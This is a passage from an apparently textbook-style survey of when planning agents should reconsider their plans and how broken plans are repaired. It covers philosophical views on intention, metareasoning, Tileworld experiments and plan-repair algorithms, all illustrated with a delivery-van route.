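It is rational to change a master plan if and only if the change has a positive *marginal expected value*, meaning that it raises the expected value of the master plan. A change can add plans, delete them or do both. For example, an agent that plans a truck's route and finds cheaper fuel has to drop its old plan for buying fuel when it adopts the new one, or it would send the truck to two filling stations when one is enough. Pollock writes that if agents could improve a master plan only by replanning from scratch, then to make a sandwich "I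 would have to replan my entire life".

Small additions work only if most plans don't interfere with each other. Pollock lets the agent presume that the value of two merged plans is the sum of their separate values, unless it finds a reason to think otherwise. He also assumes that working backwards from goals usually produces plans worth having, that a feasible amount of reasoning will reveal the clashes, and that the agent can often repair a clash without replanning from scratch. Pollock (1998), in *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans*, argues that in a complicated world the search for clashes may never end, so an agent that waited for proof that no clashes existed would never act.

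The approach resembles Simon's satisficing, but it sets no threshold for a good enough plan. The agent can accept any plan that is better than doing nothing, and should replace it once it finds a better one.

Taken literally, Pollock's rule also approves a small improvement when the agent has already found a larger one that is incompatible with it. The agent could avoid this by choosing the best improvement it has thought of, which is far easier than comparing all possible plans. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to evaluate it. Bratman's filter could reduce that computation by limiting which changes the agent considers, and Pollock's rule could then decide among them. Pollock had not built such a planner, and he left open whether a program could detect clashes efficiently.

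### Pricing a new option

Martha Pollack and the philosopher John Horty studied a similar comparison for options with a known benefit and an unknown cost. In Pollack's example, an agent has decided to catch a plane tomorrow afternoon but not whether to take a taxi or a shuttle van to the airport. Someone then proposes a lunchtime meeting.

If the meeting is at the office and likely to run late, attending may mean taking a taxi instead of the shuttle. If the shuttle costs £15 and the taxi £40, attending then adds £25 to the agent's travel costs, and the agent should go only if the meeting is worth more than that. If the meeting is at an airport hotel, the agent is going that way anyway and pays nothing extra for travel. A meeting that would not be worth a separate £15 trip may therefore be worth attending.

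In general, an option's cost in context is the lowest cost of carrying out the existing plans and the option together, minus the lowest cost of carrying out the existing plans alone. Finding these lowest costs means settling choices that the plans leave open, which may take a lot of computation. Pollack's project therefore produced an *anytime algorithm* to estimate the cost in context. The agent can interrupt it for a usable estimate or leave it running for a better one.

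The method takes the trip to the airport as given. If the agent should cancel the flight, it is wrong to treat the journey to the hotel as requiring nothing extra, because it is counting that journey as part of a plan it should have dropped.

### Whether a plan gives a reason to follow it

An agent that follows a plan without rethinking it may do something it wouldn't choose if it thought again, which can seem irrational. The best action depends on what the agent believes and wants when it acts. The plan adds nothing if it specifies that action, and following it looks like a mistake if it specifies a different one.

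One possible answer is that adopting the plan created a new reason to follow it. The problem with this answer, which philosophers call *bootstrapping*, is that any decision, however foolish, would then help to justify itself. For example, the driver at E learns that the traffic jam has cleared, so going to F first is now five minutes faster. If the earlier decision to go to D first counted as a reason worth six minutes, the slower route would become the right one merely because the driver had picked it.

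In *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001), John Broome concludes that intentions are not reasons. On his view, someone who intends an end must either take the necessary means or give up the end. A person who intends a murder can meet that requirement by dropping the intention, and has no reason to buy poison.

Promises to customers and money already spent are ordinary reasons to keep a plan, and explaining them doesn't require bootstrapping, the idea that adopting a plan itself creates a reason to follow it. The dispute is about plans that nobody else relies on and that the agent could change without losing anything.

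Bratman, who raised the bootstrapping problem himself, argues that an intention provides a *framework reason*, which affects what problems the agent works on and which options it weighs. He denies that an intention adds weight to one side of a decision. The driver's intention can keep the driver from comparing the routes, but it doesn't make going to D first worth six more minutes. For Bratman, an intention that the agent keeps without further thought is rational only if it was rational to form it and has been rational not to reconsider it since.

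In a passage that Cariani quotes, Bratman says that keeping an intention without reflection is rational if it comes from general habits of reconsideration that are reasonable for that agent to have. He judges these habits broadly by their consequences.

Richard Holton defends a similar view in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), with temptation as the main case. Someone resolves in the evening to go for a run the next morning. When morning comes, they are in a warm bed and may sincerely come to think that staying there is better. Holton calls this change *judgement shift*. If they reconsider at that point, they may rationally conclude that they should go back to sleep. Holton argues that it can still be rational not to reconsider, since the resolution was meant to withstand this kind of change. The resolution then doesn't need to count as an extra reason to run, because the person doesn't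 reopen the question.

Bratman and Holton both justify a habit first, then justify a single act because it comes from that habit. J. J. C. Smart had attacked a similar step in ethics in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956). He accused people of rule worship if they follow a generally useful rule even when they know that breaking it this time would do more good.

Rosie's figures show where this objection applies. When Rosie knows only that there is a spare tube, the chance that it is better is one in ten. Comparing the tubes takes five minutes and saves two on average. Keeping to the plan is therefore right on that particular job, even if the spare turns out to be better, by the same calculation that supports the habit.

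If the spares carry labels showing which ones are better, the one-in-ten average no longer applies to a spare whose label Rosie has read. Reading all 100 labels at six seconds each would take 10 minutes and save 200, so the habit of never looking at spares is no longer reasonable and can't justify ignoring a good one.

The habit doesn't justify keeping a plan when the agent already knows the other option is better and loses nothing by switching. The driver who knows that going to F first saves five minutes has nothing left to deliberate about, so saving deliberation is no reason to go to D. Bratman's principle about unreflective habits doesn't cover this driver, who has already compared the routes.

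Holton's runner may also think that the other option, staying in bed, is better, but has reason to distrust that judgement because the warm bed influences it and the runner will probably no longer hold it by noon. The driver has no such reason to distrust the traffic news. A runner who wakes up with a sore ankle also has no such reason to distrust the morning's judgement, since it rests on better information than the evening's.

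In Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day. The billionaire pays for the intention alone, before the afternoon, so drinking the toxin brings only illness. Someone who always carried out their intentions could sincerely form this one and collect the money. Bratman nevertheless concludes, in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), that drinking the toxin would not be rational. He asks whether the agent would later regret having abandoned the plan. A runner who stayed in bed instead of going on a planned run probably would, but someone who collected the money and didn't drink the toxin would have little reason to regret it.

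## Deciding when to reconsider a plan

Bratman and Holton judge a habit of reconsideration by its consequences, so a designer needs a way to work out which habit has the best consequences. The basic rule is that an agent should reconsider its plan when the expected gain from a better plan outweighs the computation and delay involved in finding one. The usual derivation in AI comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), where metareasoning means reasoning about what to think about and when to stop.

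### The value of thinking again

Russell and Wefald treat a computation as an action the agent can choose. The agent always has a default action α, which it will take if it stops thinking. If it has a plan, α is the plan's next step. A computation S can replace α with another action, but its only effect on the outside world is that time passes.

Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, go through the derivation. Write αₛ for the action the agent would choose after S, and U for utility. The value of S is

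V(S) = U(αₛ, taken after S) − U(α, taken now).

If waiting lowers the utility of every action by the same amount, its cost depends only on |S|, the time that S takes. Call this cost TC. Then

V(S) = [U(αₛ) − U(α)] − TC(|S|).

The part in brackets is the benefit of a better action. The agent can't know αₛ before doing S, so it has to use expected values, for example from records of similar computations. It keeps doing the computation with the highest expected value, and takes the default action once no computation has a positive expected value. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) defines an "expected value of computation" in much the same way, separating the utility of the action from the utility lost through the inference behind it.

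In the earlier example of the van at E, the planned route takes 32 minutes. Going to F first takes 27 minutes if the jam has cleared and 42 if it hasn't. Stopping for a minute to check was not worth it when the chance that the jam had cleared was one in ten.

Now the radio reports that the police are clearing the road, and the driver raises the estimated chance that it is clear to 40%. Going to F first would take 36 minutes on average, so D is still the better guess. But a driver who checks will take the 27-minute route 40% of the time and the 32-minute route otherwise, which averages 30 minutes. Checking saves two minutes of driving on average and takes one minute, for a net saving of one minute. It breaks even when the chance is 20%.

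Reconsidering a plan helps only if it changes what the agent does. If comparing the routes could only correct the estimate for one road from 12 minutes to 11, and D would still come first, the comparison would have no benefit. If a colleague can compare the routes while the driver unloads at E, the comparison causes no delay, so even a 10% chance that it changes the route justifies it.

A full calculation would also have to cover every further computation that S might lead to. Russell and Wefald avoid this by looking at one step of computation at a time and valuing it as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. This can go wrong. Suppose the comparison consists of two half-minute steps, loading the traffic data and then working out the routes. Loading the data never changes the action by itself, so its value is minus half a minute. A driver using this method would therefore never start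 the comparison, even though it is worth a minute overall.

### Noticing that something has changed

The driver reconsidered because of a radio report. An agent needs a way to get such news, and *execution monitoring* is the general term for comparing what happens with what the plan requires.

The check that takes the least computation covers only the preconditions of the next action. Before leaving A, the driver checks that the road to B is open. This misses problems further ahead. If the road from C to D closes while the van is at A, the driver finds out only at C. The check also misses changes in the goal. If the customer at F cancels, the road to F is still open, so the van makes a useless trip.

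A wider check covers the conditions that the rest of the plan needs, as Simulate did in the lazy loop. *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) describes *rationale-based monitoring*, in which the agent watches the features of the world that its plan depends on and treats a change in any of them as a reason to replan. Schut and Wooldridge note that the choice of features to watch depends heavily on the domain, which makes a general method hard to find.

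*Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities* (Doyle and Wellman, 1990) proposes that the planner record its reason for each decision when making it. The reason might be that an action couldn't otherwise go ahead, or that the alternatives were worse. When a belief changes, the agent can look up which decisions depended on it.

If the planner recorded why it rejected the other route, it would detect that the jam had cleared, which the lazy loop missed. Going to F first takes 22 minutes plus the drive from D to the depot, so the total is under 32 minutes only if that drive takes less than ten. The driver can note this ten-minute limit in advance and compare each traffic report with it, without doing any planning.

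Checking far ahead can also cause false alarms, since a road that is closed now may reopen before the van gets there. Doyle and Wellman give the example of a manufacturer that ships parts from San Diego to Los Angeles and flies them on to Detroit. If the planners switch to parts from San Francisco because of trouble in San Diego, and later switch back, telling Los Angeles each time only creates work there. It can be better to recheck a condition just before relying on it, and only if acting on a mistake would be serious enough.

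Opportunities are harder to monitor because they can come from anywhere. Doyle and Wellman mention a theorem that narrows the search. If the only change is that constraints have tightened, an optimal plan remains optimal as long as it is still feasible. The original round uses seven of the 21 roads. The driver can ignore the closure of any of the other 14, but might need to reconsider the route if one of them becomes faster.

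Even then, watching one road at a time can miss the combined effect of several changes. Suppose the drive from D to the depot falls to 14 minutes and the drive from E to F falls to five. Neither change alone makes it better to visit F first, and the first change doesn't reach the ten-minute mark. Together they cut the route that starts with F to 31 minutes, one minute less than the plan.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

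Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulation to study how readily an agent should reconsider its plans. The simulation puts a robot in a world that changes unpredictably while the robot thinks, and the experimenter can adjust both the robot and the world. They hypothesized that the best strategy for controlling deliberation depends largely on the environment.

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compares agents with different levels of commitment in a simplified Tileworld. In its experiments, performance depended on how fast the world changed and how often the agent reconsidered. The paper's *bold* agent replans only after finishing its plan, and its *cautious* agent replans before every action. The cautious agent is close to Run-Lookahead. The bold agent reconsiders less than Run-Lazy-Lookahead, which checks whether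 its plan still works.

*Principles of Intention Reconsideration* describes a similar comparison by Schut and Wooldridge. Holes appear and disappear on a 20-by-20 grid, and the agent scores by reaching them. The agent can see the whole grid, its moves always work, and it takes the shortest path to the nearest hole. *Effectiveness* is the agent's score divided by the score it could in principle have achieved. *Dynamism*, which ranged from 1 to 80, measures how fast the world changes relative to the agent. Making a plan took zero, one, two or four time steps. Each run lasted 15,000 steps, and there were 25 trials.

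Planning time slows the cautious agent most. If a hole is six moves away and planning takes four steps, the bold agent plans once and arrives after 10 steps. The cautious agent plans before each of the six moves and arrives after 30. If the hole disappears after 20 steps, only the bold agent reaches it in time. Schut and Wooldridge found that the cautious agent lost the most when planning took four steps.

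When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, and the cautious agent overtook it at a dynamism of about 28. The bold agent does worse in fast worlds because it often walks to a hole that has gone. Its advantage in slow worlds is harder to explain, since replanning shouldn't hurt when it takes no time. Schut and Wooldridge say only that the result fits the intuition that an agent should stick to its plan in a stable world. One possible reason is that the planner always picks the nearest hole instead of planning a route through several, so its choices may not lead to the highest score. If so, the bold agent's advantage came from a weakness in the planner and would not carry over to a better one.

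A simple model shows why both speed and planning time matter. Suppose that at each step there is a small probability λ that the plan becomes useless, and that the agent notices only when it next reconsiders. Reconsidering takes c steps, and the agent does it every k steps. It then loses about c/k steps to thinking for each step of action. Each time the plan fails, the agent also follows it for another k/2 steps on average before noticing. The total loss per step is roughly

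c/k + λk/2,

which is lowest when k = √(2c/λ).

| How often the plan becomes useless | Best interval if planning takes 1 step | Best interval if planning takes 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| About once in 200 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
| About once in 50 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |

The agent should reconsider twice as often if the world changes four times as fast, and half as often if planning takes four times as long. The model leaves out changes that happen during planning, and it assumes the agent reconsiders on a timer. An agent that can detect failures with little computation could keep its plan for longer and still react sooner.

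### Computing the decision during the run

A fixed level of boldness suits only the conditions its designer had in mind, so Schut and Wooldridge built an *adaptive* agent that applies Russell and Wefald's rule as it runs. The only computation it considers is reconsidering its choice of hole, and its default action is the next move in its plan.

Estimating the value of that computation properly would take too long, so the agent uses a quick substitute. It divides the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes that have probably appeared since it last deliberated. This gives a rough distance to the nearest new hole, which is likely to be closer when there are more of them. The agent reconsiders if this estimate is smaller than the distance to its chosen hole. Suppose the average distance is nine squares and the chosen hole is four squares away. With two new holes, the estimate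 is 4.5 squares, so the agent keeps going. With three, the estimate is three squares, so it reconsiders.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was more effective than both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its effectiveness came very close to the bold agent's, but the adaptive agent made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge consider this a success for the adaptive agent. That is reasonable for a robot with a battery, but the effectiveness score doesn't account for moves.

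The adaptive agent also became less committed to its plans when planning took longer, the opposite of what the simple model recommends. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning, which makes replanning sooner attractive. The agent's test for reconsidering may also contribute. It compares two distances and has no term for planning time, such as the TC in Russell and Wefald's formula, so longer planning can only make the agent reconsider more, because more holes appear in the meantime. A version that subtracted the planning time might have done better when planning was slow.

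Schut and Wooldridge gave the agent another advantage that many real agents lack by telling it how often holes appear and keeping that rate fixed. They suggested that a later version could learn the rate.

### Keeping the decision itself affordable

Deciding whether to reconsider also takes computation, which brings back the regress in Good's approach. *Intention Reconsideration Reconsidered* (Wooldridge and Parsons, 1999) defines an ideal agent as one that deliberates exactly when deliberation will change its intentions. No agent can follow that standard directly, for the same reason that Rosie's override can't be perfect. By this standard, deliberation that changes the agent's intentions is correct even if it takes more time than the change is worth.

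*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) considers agents such as a drone, which gravity pulls down while it thinks. The drone must either spend energy to stay in place or deal with having moved. Lin proves that, in general, deciding when to think is at most polynomially harder than solving the planning problem with an algorithm that ignores the time and energy that thinking takes. But this is little help to an agent that doesn't have enough computation to solve the original problem, so Lin turns to approximations.

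In Doyle and Wellman's approach, the agent can calculate expected utilities explicitly for a few large decisions, such as whether to replan everything or only a part. For the many small ones, it follows a simple procedure that the designer has justified by a separate analysis. Three such procedures, each requiring one comparison, are a note that the driver should think again if the road from D takes less than ten minutes, a rule to ignore closures on roads that the plan doesn't use, and an override that reopens the plan for any offer above £10.

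A designer can also train the agent to make this choice. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) gave an agent a fast policy and a slower planner, and trained it to choose between them in navigation and motion-planning tasks. A score helps the agent predict where the fast policy is likely to do badly. As the policy improved, the agent shifted towards using it all the time. *When Should Agents Think* (2026) addresses the same problem in language-model agents. Generating the next action repeatedly is one way to check whether old reasoning still supports it, but this takes so much computation that the paper seeks a signal that requires less.

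For a large plan, the agent also has to decide how much of it to reconsider. According to Doyle and Wellman, one of the two central decisions in replanning is which remaining parts to salvage and how to change the others. They recommend revising a part only when finding and changing the affected steps is expected to be worth more than either keeping that part as it is or replanning from scratch. Small local changes take less computation, but they can leave the agent with a worse plan than a wholesale revision would.

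The other decision is how much to prepare for trouble in advance. Suppose working out a detour takes one minute at the depot and five minutes at the roadside, with the van standing still in both cases. Preparing the detour is worthwhile only if the chance of needing it is above 20%. Most single road closures are less likely than that, so the driver should usually wait to work out a detour until it is needed. If the dispatcher can prepare detours overnight without delaying anyone, the threshold is much lower.

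### Planning while acting

Russell and Wefald's simpler formula assumes that waiting reduces the value of every action equally, so it fails when one option is about to disappear. It also assumes that the agent is idle while thinking, although many agents can act and plan at the same time.

When the driver finds the road from C to D closed, either route that starts with E is faster than either route that starts with F. A driver who knows this can set off for E at once and use the 12-minute drive to work out whether D or F should come next. This rules out only slower routes. The decision is harder when the agent doesn't yet know which first step is right.

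Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*, give an example in which a traveller has 30 minutes to reach an airport terminal. The train leaves in six minutes and takes 22. It has an 80% chance of stopping next to the terminal. Otherwise, the traveller needs a ten-minute bus ride and arrives too late. Calling a taxi takes two minutes, the drive takes 20, and paying takes either one minute or ten, with equal chances. Planning the train journey in full takes eight minutes, and planning the taxi journey takes four or eight, also with equal chances.

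If the traveller has to finish planning before acting, the train will leave before the plan for taking it is ready. The taxi works only if the taxi plan is ready after four minutes and paying takes one minute, so the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

If the traveller may act before the plan is complete, the best policy is to spend four minutes on the taxi plan. If this finds a way to arrive in time, the traveller takes the taxi. Otherwise the traveller boards the train and plans the rest on the way. The chance of success is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 85%. Most of the improvement comes from being able to board early. A traveller who chose the train immediately would succeed 80% of the time, so the four minutes spent on the taxi plan add five percentage points.

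With a deadline of 25 minutes, the train always arrives too late, and the agent would have to call the taxi before it could finish planning the taxi trip. An agent that must finish planning before it acts is therefore certain to fail, while one that calls the taxi immediately has a 50% chance of success.

Acting early also closes off options. Once the traveller is on the train, there is no time to go back for a taxi. In Elboher and colleagues' model, each partial plan starts with known actions, and taking an action eliminates every plan that doesn't start with it. The agent doesn't know how long planning will take or what it will find. Even though the world is predictable, choosing the best policy is intractable in general, so the researchers developed faster methods that give good but not always optimal results.

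In *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024) built this idea into a working planner. They found that the earlier model was too optimistic about whether a partial plan would lead to a complete one. A planner's estimates can be far off early in its search. Using a bad estimate to choose which plan to work on next wastes a little computation, but acting on one may prevent the planner from ever reaching the goal. Their planner therefore treats the information it could gain from further search as a reason to wait. Calculating the exact value of that information is again intractable, so the planner approximates it when deciding whether to keep searching or start an action.

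In tests, whenever time was tight, this planner did better than one that had to complete its plan before acting. It can start long actions early, much as a cook puts a large pot of water on to boil before deciding on the rest of the meal. When there is plenty of time, starting early helps less, and the risk of a wrong first step remains.

Another design, AgileThinker from *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), splits the work between two processes. One process plans continuously while the environment changes. The other has a strict limit on its reasoning and chooses an action near the end of each time step. The agent therefore always acts in time, even if its longer plan isn't ready or no longer fits the situation.

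## How a broken plan is repaired

To repair a plan, an agent must find out which parts still work. A list of actions gives the order of the steps but not the reasons for it, so many planners also record which earlier action supplies what each later action needs.

### Causal links

Such a record is called a *causal link*. In *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, Goldman, Kuter and Freedman write it as a triple ⟨e, p, t⟩, where e is the action that made the fact p true and t is a later step that requires p. A fact can also come from the starting state or be required by the goal.

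The delivery round has 21 links. Each of the seven drives needs the van to be in the right place and the road to be open, which makes 14. The goal needs six delivered parcels and a van at the depot, which makes seven more. These are the links that matter from C onwards, leaving out the roads that stay open:

| Supplied by | Fact | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Road C–D is open | Drive C–D |
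| Drive B–C | Van is at C | Drive C–D |
| Drive C–D | Van is at D | Drive D–E |
| Drive C–D | D's parcel is delivered | Goal |
| Drive D–E | Van is at E | Drive E–F |
| Drive D–E | E's parcel is delivered | Goal |
| Drive E–F | Van is at F | Drive F–depot |
| Drive E–F | F's parcel is delivered | Goal |
| Drive F–depot | Van is at the depot | Goal |

When the road from C to D closes, the link in the top row breaks. SHOPFixer, a repair program by Goldman and colleagues, indexes its links by fact, so it can look up the closed road to find the drive that depends on it without simulating the rest of the plan. The cleared jam between D and the depot breaks no link, so an agent that relies only on links misses the change, as the lazy loop did.

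Links can also cause false alarms, because a need can sometimes be met in several ways and a link records only one. Goldman and colleagues give the example of a step that requires some employee to be at a monitoring station. If the link names one employee and that person leaves, SHOPFixer may treat the step as broken even though a colleague is at the next station. The program then does some unnecessary planning, but it doesn't miss real damage. Working out exactly which steps are broken could, in the worst case, require solving hard satisfiability problems.

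Damage can spread along the links. Without the drive from C to D, the van isn't at D for the drive to E, so it isn't at E for the drive to F, and so on. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, calculates how many actions one failure puts in doubt on average, counting the broken action and everything that depends on it. In a chain of n actions where each depends on the one before, the average is (n + 1)/2, or four for the seven-drive round. For eight drives, it is 4.5 if one van makes them all and 2.5 if two vans make four each.

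These averages are upper limits on the real damage, because the drives after D only require the van to reach D by some route.

### Repairing the delivery round by hand

The van is at C, 30 minutes into the round, with the drives C–D, D–E, E–F and F–depot still to come. The plan depends on the condition that the road from C to D is open, and that condition has failed. The driver cannot reopen the road, so the repair must remove the C–D drive from the plan.

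Removing that drive leaves two conditions unmet. The van must be at D before it can drive to E, and D's parcel must be delivered to meet the goal. The planner now only has to find a way from C to D. The fastest route goes through E and takes 22 minutes.

The driver checks the new plan by simulating it step by step. The van reaches E at 42 minutes and delivers the parcel there, reaches D at 52, passes through E again at 62, reaches F at 72 and returns to the depot at 82. Every road is open and every parcel arrives, so the repair works.

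It is also eight minutes slower than the best plan, which goes from D straight to F and finishes at 74. The links show that the drive from D to E had two uses in the old plan, delivering E's parcel and putting the van at E for the drive to F. The van has now delivered that parcel on the way to D, so only the second use remains. The direct road from D to F takes 12 minutes, while the two drives through E take 20, so replacing them with the direct road gives the best plan. An agent that stops at the first repair that works won't look for this improvement.

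### Getting back to the old plan

One of the earliest repair systems was PLANEX, which monitored the plans of Shakey, a robot that used the STRIPS planner and pushed boxes between rooms. *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse* (Kambhampati and Hendler, 1992) mentions a film in which Charley Rosen, the founder of Shakey's laboratory, moves the boxes while the robot is carrying out its plan. PLANEX could recover from this interference.

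STRIPS stored *triangle tables*, which recorded how the steps of a plan depended on the state of the world. A program can use such a table to work backwards from the goal and find the smallest set of facts that must hold at each point for the rest of the plan to succeed. If someone pushes a box back to where it was two steps ago, the facts for that earlier point hold again, and the robot can resume the plan from that point.

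According to Kambhampati and Hendler, STRIPS replanned only by trying to restart from a step the robot had already carried out. That wouldn't help the van, because the rest of the plan from every earlier point uses the closed road. But a driver can extend the idea by planning a way to rejoin the old plan further on. Rejoining it at D takes 22 minutes and leaves 30 minutes of the old plan, for a total of 52. Rejoining at F, with all the parcels delivered, takes 34 minutes and leaves 10, for a total of 44, so the nearest place to rejoin a plan is not always the best one.

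STRIPS also couldn't change the middle of a stored plan. It could reuse only the whole plan or an unbroken stretch of it. Kambhampati and Hendler's system, PRIAR, removed this restriction by storing a *validation structure*, an explanation of why the plan is correct. This structure covers the links between steps and the planner's decisions about how to break large tasks into smaller ones.

PRIAR first matches the old plan to the new situation and marks the differences. It then finds where the explanation no longer holds. If a step no longer serves a purpose, PRIAR removes it. For example, a driver who planned to fetch a trolley for a heavy parcel no longer needs the trolley if the customer cancels. If nothing in the plan now meets a need, PRIAR adds a *refit task*, such as "get the van to D", without yet deciding how to do it. Finally, the ordinary planner works out how to do the refit tasks,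 favoring options that it estimates will disturb the rest of the plan least. The planner can still backtrack, so PRIAR ends up planning from scratch if the changes are large enough.

In tests that involved rearranging blocks, PRIAR reduced the computation needed for planning by a factor of as much as 10 to 100. It does this by solving a few small problems instead of one large one, and keeping the validation structure up to date takes little computation by comparison. How much it saves also depends on how slowly the underlying planner plans from scratch, and planners have become much faster since 1992.

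Other programs of the time did not use such an explanation. CHEF, for example, patched stored plans with rules specific to its subject, then tested the patched plans in a simulator. Kambhampati and Hendler object that such patches can be wrong even according to the program's own knowledge, because the rules ignore how the steps depend on one another.

### Removing actions, then adding them

Research on planning from scratch later moved ahead of research on repair. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt responded in *Plan Repair as an Extension of Planning* by turning existing planners into repair programs. They divide repair into removing actions that block the goal and adding actions that lead to it. A planner can already add actions, so it only needs a way to choose which ones to remove.

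Suppose a driver finds a flat tyre before an important meeting. Adding an action, changing the tyre, would fix the plan but might make the driver late. It may be better to remove the drive from the plan and take a taxi, but a program that can only add actions could not make that repair.

Trying every possible removal would take too long, since a plan of 20 actions has over a million subsets. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt's program starts at the edges of the plan, with actions that depend directly on the starting state or that produce goals or unused effects. It removes small groups of these and uses the planner's own *heuristic* to estimate quickly how much work each remaining plan would take to complete. The planner then tries to complete the most promising one. If none of them works, the program follows the causal links one step further into the plan and removes larger groups. If these removals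 also fail, it eventually discards the whole plan and replans from scratch.

On the delivery round, the program would first try plans that each leave out one drive. Completing the plan without C–D gives the 82-minute repair. If that had failed, the next groups of drives to remove would each contain two neighbouring drives. The program merges overlapping groups, and in a single chain of drives each group overlaps the next, so it would go straight to discarding the whole plan. It would never try keeping just the final drive from F, the only remaining drive that the best plan uses.

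The experiments used more than 250 repair problems about moving balls, transporting parcels and flying rockets. With a limit of 200 seconds per problem, repair was faster than replanning with the same planner in all but a few cases, and it solved some problems that the planner couldn't solve from scratch in time. It also beat an earlier repair program, GPG, on the ball and parcel problems but not on the rocket problems. In one parcel problem, repair backtracked 228 times, compared with 45 for planning from scratch, because what was left of the old plan led the planner's heuristic in the wrong direction.

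### Local search and plan stability

Another way to repair a plan is to make small changes to it until it works. *Planning Through Stochastic Local Search and Temporal Action Graphs in LPG* (2011) describes LPG, a planner that works this way even when it has no old plan. LPG keeps a draft plan with flaws, such as an action that needs a fact nothing supplies. It picks a flaw and either adds an action that supplies the fact or removes the action that needs it. It usually makes the change that looks best, with some random choices so it doesn't get stuck.

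LPG can repair a plan by starting from the old one instead of a nearly empty draft. On the delivery round, the old plan has one flaw. Removing the drive from C to D leaves the plan with no way to get the van to D. Adding a drive from E to D fixes that but requires the van to be at E, and adding a drive from C to E completes the repair.

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, built a repair method on LPG and compared it with replanning from scratch. They were interested in *plan stability*, or how much of the old plan survives in the new one. Their measure of the distance between an old plan π and a new plan π′ is

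D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|.

The first term counts the actions that only the old plan contains, and the second counts those that only the new plan contains. If an action occurs twice in one plan and once in the other, it adds one to the distance. A smaller distance means a more stable plan. From C onwards, the two ways of finishing the delivery round compare as follows:

| Stops after C | Old drives dropped | New drives added | Distance | Reaches F | Back at depot |
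|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, D, E, F, depot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 72 minutes | 82 minutes |
| E, D, F, depot | 3 | 3 | 6 | 64 minutes | 74 minutes |

Fox and colleagues changed the starting state or the goals before the agent began to act. They found that repair kept plans more stable than replanning did and could also be faster. Tewari reports that in one group of their tests, the DriverLog-Time problems, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0%. These figures don't show how much each method changes whole plans or plans for other types of problem. Tewari also reports that repair's advantage grew with the size of the problem.

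Goldman and colleagues extended the LPG repair method to handle disturbances after the agent has started acting, and tested it alongside SHOPFixer on three types of problem. Across more than 700 planning and repair problems, they also found that repair took less computation than replanning and kept plans more stable. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) reports a similar difference in stability for travel plans. After an attraction closed, replanning from the old itinerary kept 81% of it, while replanning from scratch kept 35%.

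Some of the instability of replanning may come from arbitrary choices. Going round the ring in the opposite direction also takes 70 minutes, so a planner that ran again at the depot could reverse the whole route for no reason. The distance from the old plan would be 14, because every drive would change. A planner that used the old plan to break ties would avoid this, even if it otherwise started from scratch.

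None of the repair methods described so far guarantees the smallest possible distance. A designer can get that guarantee by making the distance the cost that an ordinary planner minimizes. Reusing an old action has zero cost, up to the number of times the old plan contained it. Every other action in the new plan has a cost of one, as does every old action that the new plan leaves out. The total cost is then exactly D, so a planner that always finds a minimum-cost plan will find the most stable repair.

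The guarantee requires more computation. The planner has to track which old actions it has used, and one way of doing so increases the van's problem at C from 42 actions and 34 facts to 51 actions and 47 facts. It also has to prove that no plan with a smaller distance exists. If the old plan is empty, each action adds one to the distance, so the most stable repair is the shortest plan. Finding the most stable repair is therefore at least as hard in general as finding a shortest plan.

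The most stable repair can also be a poor one. The van could go from C to D through A, B, E, F or the depot and then follow the old plan. All five repairs are at a distance of three from the old plan, the minimum, but they finish between 82 and 100 minutes into the round. The designer can break ties by driving time, which selects the route through E. But a planner that puts stability first will never choose the 74-minute plan, because its distance is six.

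The measure ignores the order of actions. A plan to phone a customer and then load the van has a distance of zero from a plan to do these in the opposite order, even if the customer needed the call by nine o'clock. Goldman and colleagues therefore use *normalized compression distance*, which compares the size of two plans compressed together with their sizes when compressed separately. If the plans are alike, the second adds little to the compressed file. Patrón and Birch propose another alternative in *Plan proximity*. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) counts changes to flights, hotels and visits instead of actions.

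### Repairing hierarchical plans

An agent with a *hierarchical plan* stores it as a tree. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the planner uses recipes called *methods* to break a large task into smaller ones and finally into actions. For example, one method for delivering a parcel might be to park, ring the bell and hand it to the customer. If something goes wrong, the agent can replace one branch of the tree and leave the others alone.

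*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) studies three programs that repair plans in different ways. Suppose the driver has parked at D and rung the bell, but nobody answers. A second method is to walk next door, ring the bell and hand the parcel to the neighbour.

SHOPFixer uses its causal links to find the earliest step, either an action or a larger task, whose preconditions are no longer met. It keeps the actions the agent has already carried out and restarts the planner just above the failed step in the tree. If it reaches a dead end, it *backjumps* to the most recent decision related to the problem, skipping any unrelated decisions made since.

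IPyHOPPER stores no links. It looks for another way to carry out the task that the failed action belonged to, and moves up the tree only if every option fails. It then simulates the rest of the plan and repeats the process if another action fails. At a dead end, it undoes its latest decision first, whether or not that decision contributed to the dead end.

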